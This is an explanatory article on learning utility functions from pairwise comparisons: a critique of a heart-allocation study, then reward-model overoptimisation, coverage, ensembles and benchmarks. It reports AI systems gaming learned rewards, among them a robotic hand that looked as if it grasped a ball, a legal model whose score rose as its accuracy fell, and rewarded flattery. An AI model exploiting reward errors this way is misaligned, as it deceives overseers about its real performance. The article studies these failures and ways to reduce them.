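The survey went to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. The algorithm needed an average of 39.8 answers per person (range 17 to 74), and each participant then answered ten random questions as a test. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, all but one had at least a bachelor's degree, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. Zilberstein and colleagues don't report how many were patients, donors or transplant staff. By contrast, 396 of the 702 responses to the network's exercise came from transplant hospital professionals and 138 from patients or caregivers.

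Another 22 people, 46% of those who started, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the analysis excludes them. If people who found the comparisons confusing were more likely to quit, the results make the method look more accurate than it would be for the public.

### How well the weights predicted answers

On average, a participant's learned function correctly predicted 75.8% of their ten test answers. A "too close to call" answer counts as an error unless the two utilities are exactly equal. Excluding the 12 such answers raises the average to 80.0%. If a prediction also counts as correct when it favours the wrong option by no more than 0.1, accuracy is 91.2%, or 93.6% with those 12 answers excluded.

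A tolerance of 0.1 is generous, equivalent to 4.6 years of life per heart on the study's scales with the average weights. In the sample question, the average weights favour B by 0.084, so for someone with those weights, the prediction would count as correct whichever option they chose. The exact figure better shows how well the function predicts close decisions. Zilberstein and colleagues don't report how often equal weights, or another participant's weights, would have predicted the same answers. They also didn't repeat any questions to measure how often people contradict themselves, so it is hard to tell how far 80% is from the best possible result.

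The test answers also show that the target error of 0.05 doesn't measure how accurate the weights were. The algorithm guarantees that error only for linear utility and error-free answers. Two profiles of length 1 with no negative entries are at most √2 apart, so weights within 0.05 of the truth can misjudge a utility gap by at most 0.07. Yet about 6% of the clear preferences contradicted the predictions by more than 0.1, so some participants must have made mistakes or had nonlinear utility.

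Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices, and Zilberstein and colleagues used these explanations to look for patterns that linear weights would miss. They gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations and asked them to predict the person's test answers. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly, and the language models predicted 65% to 73%. A version that also received the linear weights reached 79.2%, the best result for a language model.

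The difference is 107 against 103 out of 130 test answers, which could easily be chance. The result suggests that the explanations didn't contain much useful information beyond the weights, at least for these models. It is weaker evidence that people's values are linear, since Zilberstein and colleagues didn't fit curves or interactions to the answers. Many of the questions used for learning also compared two similar profiles, and a curved function looks almost straight over a short distance.

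### From weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 weight vectors and looked for a policy with high utility under the average weights. They used a simulator that replays historical records of donors and adult patients. For January to March 2019, a program that was given the arriving hearts and patients in advance computed the best possible allocation. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that information. When a heart arrives, the learned policy takes each patient's predicted gain in life years, adds a correction for the other objectives, and offers the heart to the patient with the highest total.

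They tested the policy on data from April to December 2019 and compared it with the current rules and with a greedy rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The last column shows what perfect foresight would have achieved.

| Objective | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
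| One-year waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| One-year transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

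The optimised policy is better than current policy on five objectives and worse on travel distance, with hearts travelling an average of 121 miles (20%) farther. It also does slightly worse than the greedy rule on life years and the one-year transplant rate.

About nine-tenths of the gain in utility over current policy comes from life years. Someone who cared only about life years and distance would prefer current policy only if they weighted distance at least 2.7 times as heavily as life years. The optimised policy would therefore beat current policy under almost any plausible weights, so this comparison is a poor test of the elicited weights.

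The weights matter more in the comparison with the greedy rule, which doesn't use them. The greedy rule gives biologically disadvantaged patients fewer transplants than current policy does, while the optimised policy gives both disadvantaged groups more. The difference in utility is only 0.011, and Zilberstein and colleagues don't report how much it might vary by chance.

The life years are also predictions, from statistical models fitted to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test months. The greedy rule and the optimised policy use these predictions to choose patients, and the simulation uses the same predictions to score the choices. If the models overestimate the gain for some patients, both policies will tend to choose those patients, and the simulation will count years that they would not live. Current policy doesn't use the predictions, so it doesn't get this advantage. The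 rise from 4.5 to 10.1 years may therefore be an overestimate.

### What the ratios measure

Zilberstein and colleagues describe their policy as near-optimal because its utility is 0.95 of the best possible. This ratio measures how well the optimiser maximised the utility they elicited, but it can't show whether that utility is right. If the survey had wrongly put all the weight on distance, a good optimiser could still have found a policy with short journeys and a ratio near 1.

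The ratio also depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. The study's scale for life years starts at 5, for example, and its scale for waiting-list survival starts at 50%. If every objective started at zero instead, with the same value for each extra year, percentage point or mile, all four utilities would rise by 0.53. People's preferences between policies would be the same, but the ratio would be 0.84 for current policy, 0.96 for the greedy rule and 0.975 for the optimised policy.

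The share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on differences in utility. Perfect foresight would raise utility by 0.158 over current policy. The greedy rule achieves 77% of this improvement and the optimised policy 84%.

An independent test would be to show people the results of the three policies, without naming the policies, and ask which results they prefer. New participants recruited outside universities would be especially useful. Zilberstein and colleagues report no such test, although it would need only a few questions per person.

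### Weights and scales

The weight of 0.28 on waiting-list survival is the value of raising survival from 50% to 100%, but across the four columns of results above, survival varies by only 0.3 percentage points. Moving to a different range without changing a person's values means adjusting each weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × (new range ÷ old range)

The results are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The last column below shows the average weights after this conversion, for scales that run from the worst to the best of the four results.

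| Objective | Scale in the study | Mean weight | Range of the four results | Converted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 4.53 to 10.21 | 0.72 |
| One-year waiting-list survival | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 87.3% to 87.6% | 0.01 |
| One-year transplant rate | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 45.4% to 50.3% | 0.06 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 58.8% to 67.3% | 0.07 |
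| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 56.2% to 60.0% | 0.04 |
| Miles per heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 322 to 745 | 0.10 |

Both sets of weights describe the same preferences. Survival falls from second place to last because these policies hardly differ on it, even though people still care about it just as much.

Analysts often rescale each objective so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. If they keep the old weights, they unknowingly change the trade-offs between objectives. One percentage point of survival is worth about 0.26 years of life per heart on the original scales, but about 14 years on the new scales with the old weights.

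Using new scales with the old weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a new policy raises waiting-list survival from 87.3% to 87.6% but reduces life years gained from 10 to 7 per heart. On the original scales, the gain in survival adds 0.002 to utility and the loss of life years subtracts 0.065, so the new policy is clearly worse. On the new scales with the old weights, the gain adds 0.28 and the loss subtracts 0.20, so the new policy looks better. If the scales are reset each year to match the available policies, the system's values will also change each year, even though people's preferences haven't.

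Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this mistake, since their published utilities match the original scales. It is safer to store the function in natural units, such as 0.0218 for each year of life per heart and 0.0056 for each percentage point of survival. With these values, a year of life per heart is worth about 540 miles of travel. But a weight as small as the one on distance can be very imprecise. For a person with the average weights, rescaled to length 1, the weight on distance is 0.08. An error of 0.05 in either direction would put it between 0.03 and 0.13, so a year of life per heart could be worth from about 340 to 1,450 miles.

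## Why accurate predictions can still mislead an optimiser

Zilberstein and colleagues checked each participant's learned function by using it to predict ten more answers. A function can pass a test like this perfectly and still lead an optimiser to a bad choice. Suppose a person's true utility u and the learned function û are

u(x) = x₁ − 0.5x₂
û(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂

For a language model's reply, x₁ could be how well the reply answers the question and x₂ how much it flatters the user. The designer doesn't know that this person dislikes flattery, so they don't reverse the sign of x₂ the way the sign of miles was reversed in the heart study. If x₂ is 0 in every pair the person compares, both functions reduce to x₁, and the learned one predicts all of the person's choices correctly.

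An optimiser then chooses between (1, 0) and (0.5, 2). The learned function scores them 1 and 1.5, so the optimiser picks the second. The person's utilities are 1 and −0.5, so the person prefers the first.

Because x₂ = 0 in all the comparisons, any weight on x₂ fits the person's answers equally well. The value of +0.5 must therefore come from something other than those answers, such as a neural network's random starting weights. Adding more comparisons with x₂ = 0 would not make the value any less arbitrary.

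### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues distinguish two goals. The first is to predict which option a person truly prefers in new pairs drawn from the same source as the old ones. The second is to recover the weights, with error measured as the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

Prediction is easy when the answers contain no mistakes. A function that gets more than 5% of pairs wrong has less than a 0.6% chance of agreeing with 100 random answers, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. There are infinitely many linear functions to rule out, so 100 answers may not be enough, but the number needed is only of order

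(d + log(1/q)) / ε

where d is the number of objectives, ε the permitted share of wrong predictions and q the permitted chance of failure. The pairs can come from any source, as long as it stays the same.

Recovering the weights from the same data can be impossible. If one option is better on every objective, anyone with no negative weights prefers it, so the comparison doesn't narrow down their weights. If every pair is like this, any estimate with no negative weights predicts every answer, however far it is from the true weights. For example, someone who cares only about objective 1 and someone who cares only about objective 2 have weight vectors √2 apart, so any single estimate is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) away from one of them.

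If people's mistakes follow a known pattern, we can use them to infer how much people care about each objective. Suppose one option is better by 0.8 on objective 1 and by 0.2 on objective 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who cares only about objective 1 chooses it 69% of the time, and someone who cares only about objective 2 chooses it 55% of the time. But this means they choose the other option, which is worse on both objectives, 31% and 45% of the time. A larger multiplier on the utility gap would make such mistakes rarer, but they would still be the only source of information about the weights.

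### Near-ties

With noisy answers, there is no limit to how many comparisons even prediction can require. Ge and colleagues prove this using a source that always produces the same pair of nearly identical profiles. If their utilities differ by 0.001, a person chooses the better one 50.025% of the time under Bradley-Terry. By the same inequality as in the bandit example, identifying the better profile with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent answers, and the number grows as the profiles become more alike. Ge and colleagues also show that efficient prediction is possible if the source spreads its pairs smoothly in every direction, since few of them are then nearly tied.

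Choosing the wrong option in this pair loses only 0.001 in utility, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Prediction error gives that mistake the same weight as one that loses 1. Alovisetti and colleagues' standard for rankings avoids this problem by allowing two items to be in the wrong order only if their utilities differ by less than ε. The top item in such a ranking is therefore less than ε worse than the best one. For a given amount of noise and number of items, the number of observations needed grows roughly with 1/ε², however close the closest pair is.

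Near-ties can still matter if the function will be reused. Suppose a person compares (0.501, 0.499) with (0.499, 0.501), and their weights on the two objectives are 0.75 and 0.25. The first profile is better by 0.001. A system that gets this pair wrong will give objective 2 the larger weight, and will then prefer (0, 1) to (1, 0), even though (0, 1) is worse by 0.5.

### Coverage

How reliable a learned function is on a new comparison depends on how the new options differ from each other, and on whether earlier pairs differed in the same way. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make this precise for linear utility and Bradley-Terry answers. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the ones that fit n comparisons best. Their bound, which holds with probability 1 − q, is

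‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/q)) / n )

The distance on the left-hand side is the root-mean-square difference, over the compared pairs, between the utility gap that ŵ predicts and the true gap. The bound therefore implies that the typical error shrinks as answers accumulate, halving when n is four times as large. The constant C grows exponentially with the range of utilities, like the factor in many of the bandit bounds.

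These errors are measured only on pairs that people have compared. Suppose 99% of the pairs differ by 1 on feature 1 only, and 1% differ by 1 on feature 2 only. If the typical error is 0.05, the first weight can be off by at most about 0.05, but the second can be off by 0.5 because it affects only 1% of the pairs. If no pair differs on feature 2, the second weight can be off by any amount without changing the typical error.

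For a new comparison between options that differ by z, the error in the predicted gap is at most

‖ŵ − w‖_Σ · √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

where Σ is the matrix that records how the compared pairs differed. The second factor measures coverage, and it is small if z points in directions in which many compared pairs differed a lot. In the example with 99% and 1%, it is about 1 for a new pair that differs by 1 on feature 1. For (0.5, 2) and (1, 0), which differ by −0.5 and 2, it is about 20, so a typical error of 0.05 on the old pairs allows an error of 1 on this one.

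If the pairs vary at least somewhat in every direction, the bound also limits the ordinary distance between ŵ and w, so accurate prediction implies accurate recovery of w. Ge and colleagues extend this result to other known noise curves.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

An optimiser looks for the highest learned score, which is the true utility plus an error. Options with large positive errors are therefore more common among its choices than among options picked at random. In the two-feature example, suppose x₁ can be anything from 0 to 1 and x₂ anything from 0 up to a limit:

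| Limit on x₂ | Option chosen | Learned score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 10) | 6 | −4 |

The option (1, 0) is available in every row and is always best for the person. Giving the optimiser more options makes the outcome worse, although the learned score keeps rising.

Rare errors can have the same effect as large gaps in coverage. Suppose a reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 perfectly but scores the other one, which is useless, above every good reply. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a useless reply, so the model predicts at least 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But an optimiser that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies will pick a useless one 63% of the time, rising to 99% with 5,000 replies.

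More data does not always help. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which choosing the option with the highest fitted score has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose A has a utility of 1, B has a utility of 0, and B appears in only one comparison, against A. Under Bradley-Terry, B has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, its fitted score rises as high as the designer permits, and the system picks B. Adding a million comparisons between A and a third option makes the average error tiny but leaves the expected regret at about 0.27.

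Errors do not always mislead an optimiser. The same error on every output does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Independent random errors are also fairly harmless. Suppose utilities and errors both follow bell curves centred on 0, and the variance of the errors is half that of the utilities. An option with a learned score of 3 has an expected utility of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected utility of 4. The expected utility is lower than the score, but options with higher scores are still better on average. True utility falls only if the errors grow in the direction the optimiser is moving, as they do in the table.

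### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with people because estimating the true utility of an optimised system's outputs takes many human answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

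They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. For both, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the replies had moved from the original model's. This is the average, over the new system's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.19 for the better of two replies and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

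With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. In the first curve, α measures how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β measures how strongly it bends back down. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

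Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues think the decline after the peak comes mainly from replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer replies are always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

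The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is also a neural network trained on people's comparisons, so it may share some of the proxies' errors. An experiment that uses it also can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

### Later measurements

The same pattern has appeared with other methods and other kinds of score. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges the replies. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

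*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline when the score comes from a written list of criteria rather than from comparisons. In training on medical questions, the optimised score and a separate gold score rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the optimised score kept rising to 72%. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to comparisons.

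KL divergence is an unreliable guide to how much optimisation is safe. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), language models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without an immediate collapse. A 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family overoptimised severely at similar distances.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% (from 42 correct answers to 28) between training steps 15 and 45, while the score it was trained on rose. The logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007, which suggests that the model had barely changed. But if that figure is an average per token, as training logs often report, whole replies had changed much more. After the full training run, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only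 four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal phrases.

The most systematic recent study asks how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain in true utility is roughly proportional to

√( min(log M, K) )

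where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. They derive this from a model in which each reply's utility is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons include at most 2M different replies, and nothing is known about the others. The best of m independent draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations, so the gain grows very slowly with the data. If it is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

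The test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, spread over up to 1,000 prompts. Each proxy's peak was the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore strongly supports diminishing returns but doesn't determine their exact form.

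The assumption of independent utilities is the opposite of the linear form, under which a few dozen answers can be enough to score every option. The theory allows for some overlap between prompts, but a comparison never provides information about a reply that wasn't in it. Neural networks do generalise to new replies, so the formula's close fit to them is surprising. The reason may be that the study increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The result may therefore be a weaker guide to how gains grow when a designer chooses pairs to fill gaps in coverage. Locating the peaks also requires the gold score, so a designer who has only the proxy may optimise past them.

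Researchers disagree about whether the decline is inevitable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes overoptimisation as unavoidable because the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work from 2025 showing that, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Both can be right, because some error in the learned reward is unavoidable in practice, but whether it causes a decline depends on which options the optimiser can reach.

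### Pessimism about poorly covered directions

One remedy is to score each option by its lowest possible utility, as one version of the housing method did. In the two-feature example, the data fix the weight on x₁ at 1. If the designer knows only that the weight on x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the lowest possible utility is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for (0.5, 2) and 1 for (1, 0), so the system correctly picks (1, 0).

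Zhu and colleagues prove that this approach makes regret fall as comparisons accumulate in their four-option case. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest pessimistic score. The true utility of x̂ is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of x*. So the regret can't be larger than the gap between the true utility of x* and its pessimistic score. That gap is small if the data cover x* well. The data don't have to cover the bad options, because a poorly covered option gets a low score and the system avoids it. Zhu and colleagues also show that, given how well the data cover the best option, no method can improve on this worst-case regret by more than a constant factor.

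The guarantee is weak if the best option is unusual. Suppose the person likes x₂, with a weight of +0.5. Then (0.5, 2) is worth 1.5 to them, but the pessimistic system gives them (1, 0), which is worth 1. Pessimism also needs a reference point, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. In the example, the reference is an option with x₂ = 0. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common kind of option in the data, so that the score penalises options that differ from those people have compared.

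For a linear function, a simple formula based on the coverage factor above gives the penalty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, because nobody can list all the networks that fit the answers.

### Ensembles

An ensemble approximates that list with a few networks trained separately on the same comparisons. The networks should agree on scores that the data determine and may differ on the rest. Suppose three networks learn weights of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6 on x₂. They all score (1, 0) at 1, but they score (0.9, 2) at 2.5, 1.1 and −0.3. An optimiser that ranks options by their average score picks (0.9, 2), which averages 1.1 but has a true utility of −0.1. One that ranks options by their lowest score picks (1, 0).

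This works only if at least one network underestimates the score. If the weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even the lowest score for (0.5, 2) would be 1.1, and all three networks would wrongly rank it above (1, 0). Networks built from the same pretrained language model may well share such errors, and their agreement would then make the score look more reliable than it is.

The evidence suggests that ensembles of reward models can reduce the harm but not remove it. Aouad and colleagues cite Thomas Coste and colleagues and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues as showing the reduction, and Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking". Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the improvements Coste and colleagues found as limited. In their own experiments, they tried both the average and the lowest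 score of several reward models, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

### Staying near the data

The usual safeguard in training language models is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

score − b · log(new probability of the reply / original probability)

The number b sets the strength of the penalty. If people compared replies from the original model, staying close to that model keeps the replies similar to those in the data. Zhu and colleagues see this as an approximate form of pessimism, which gives the penalty a theoretical justification.

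Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier and didn't raise the score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, says that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also supports the penalty, reporting that well-tuned training with it kept the model close to its starting point, while training without a reference model led to overoptimisation that smaller updates did not prevent.

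Limiting how far a system can diverge also limits how much it can improve. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a KL limit of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations of utility, so doubling the maximum gain requires allowing four times the divergence. They recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A looser limit risks overoptimisation, and a tighter one wastes some of the information in the data.

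A designer can also leave the original model unchanged and only choose among its replies. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that learns to tell which of two replies is better, then picks one through a tournament. If each reply has at least a 10% chance of being good, 47 replies are enough for a 99% chance that one of them is. They prove exactly when a system can learn to find a good reply reliably. The training data come from the same model as the replies the system later chooses from, so its choices stay within the range the data cover. But the theory treats replies as simply good or bad, and the training data mark every acceptable reply in a set, which is more information than a pairwise comparison provides. The system also can't find a good reply to a prompt if the original model never produces one.

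All of these methods need a way to tell when optimisation has gone too far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment that split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The designer can then optimise against one model and monitor the score from the other. This catches errors that come from the particular pairs in one half. It would probably miss the error in the two-feature example, because x₂ is 0 in both halves, so neither contains information about its weight.

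### New comparisons on what the optimiser proposes

Asking people about the optimiser's proposals fills the gaps directly. When the optimiser proposes (0.5, 2), the system has a person compare it with (1, 0). They prefer (1, 0), so the weight on x₂ must be below 0.25. If the system lowers its estimate to 0.2, the optimiser may next propose (1, 2). The person again prefers (1, 0), so the weight must be negative. After two questions, the system no longer rewards flattery. Nobody needed to know beforehand which feature would cause trouble, because the optimiser's proposals revealed it.

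Gao and colleagues predicted that if the language model covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that the formula's coefficients, α and β, stay the same from round to round.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds in a simulation. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label a 410-million-parameter language model's replies to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and for most methods the gains faded after the third round. This broadly matches the formula's prediction, though the experiment didn't test the formula.

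Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as training only on the latest round. A reward model trained only on the latest replies may lose accuracy on earlier kinds of reply, and the optimiser can then return to them. Restarting each round of optimisation from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go, while continuing from an overoptimised model often failed to correct the overoptimisation.

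The new comparisons cover only what one optimiser proposes, so another AI system may find different errors. They also help only if people can judge the proposals. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people watching preferred those clips, so more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake.

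## Reward models for language models and robots, and how far they can be reused

Training a robot by trial and error can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare clips from a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a reward function to their answers, and used it to score the rest. They needed a function rather than a list of winning clips because each training step changes the policy, which then does things that nobody has compared.

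The system runs three processes at the same time. One uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to collect more predicted reward. Another shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The third refits the reward function, a neural network, to all the answers so far.

The network gives each moment of a clip a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's utility in the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability can exceed 95%. A single careless answer about an easy pair therefore can't distort the function much.

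Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. For the simulated robot tasks, they made 700 comparisons, covering at most 47 minutes of behaviour. About an hour of answers was enough to teach a backflip, a behaviour whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

Christiano and colleagues report that collecting human comparisons throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. The function only had to work for one policy in one environment, while people kept supplying new comparisons. At least one of these conditions no longer holds when someone reuses the function later.

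### From clips to replies

Engineers usually build a reward model for text out of a language model, which turns a prompt x and a reply y into a long list of numbers, h(x, y), called a hidden representation. In the standard design, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call an explicit reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

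r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

This is a linear utility function with learned features. Training on comparisons adjusts both the weights u and the network that produces h. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every reply the policy generates, which is half a million replies in a run of 1,000 steps with 500 replies per step.

Sometimes a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many of their reward models on 270,000 comparisons made by GPT-4o. These models learn GPT-4o's judgments, so they represent people's values only as well as those judgments do.

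### New prompts and new replies

RewardBench 2 measures how well reward models score text they haven't seen. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct reply and three incorrect ones, and gets a point if the correct one scores highest, so random guessing gives 25%. Another group of questions has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the right ones.

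The best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1. It scored 98.4 on spotting off-topic replies but only 66.3 on checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to judge the replies, scored 79.5 overall and was the best at mathematics.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from other tests. Harder questions explain some of the difference, but some may come from overlap between the original test and training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of the Skywork dataset removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in the original test.

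*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) used RewardBench 2 as one of five tests. But RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise correct replies. Malik and colleagues chose this focus to avoid imposing subjective preferences. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the trade-offs a particular person would make.

*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It takes four replies in different styles and pairs each with a request written to suit it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, and a longer, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scores formal replies higher would get the first request right and the second wrong. The leader on RewardBench 2 averages 68.0 here, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a related model it beat by 5.7 points on RewardBench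 2, averages 70.0.

A reward model can be accurate on the subject it was trained on and fail completely on others. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems. The models ranked 97% of new pairs from the same source correctly, but only 51% of pairs from general chat and programming, which is about chance. The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the training data were narrow, so models trained on a broader mixture should do better.

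### A different policy

A developer with a good reward model might use it to train a new language model. Malik and colleagues tested this with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been trained on example replies but not yet on comparisons. They trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, against 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and programming.

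They also used the reward models to choose the best of 16 replies from the same model. The table shows the range of results for each group of reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
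| 2 built on Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 3 poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 replies, but training against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine that matched the policy improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the size of the improvement barely depended on their benchmark scores. A low score on RewardBench 2 is therefore a useful warning, but a high score isn't enough to identify the best reward model for training a given policy.

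Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage. This is stricter than requiring the same model family, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started as Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The evidence comes from only one starting policy and three mismatched reward models, although the gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy.

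The experiment doesn't establish the cause. Choosing among 16 replies can only select something the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy far from its usual replies, where errors in the score matter more. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A reward model built on Llama might therefore push Tulu towards Llama's style without improving its answers.

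Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results from using each model to choose among 16 replies. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the replies, because stronger ones got so many right that the choice mattered less. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

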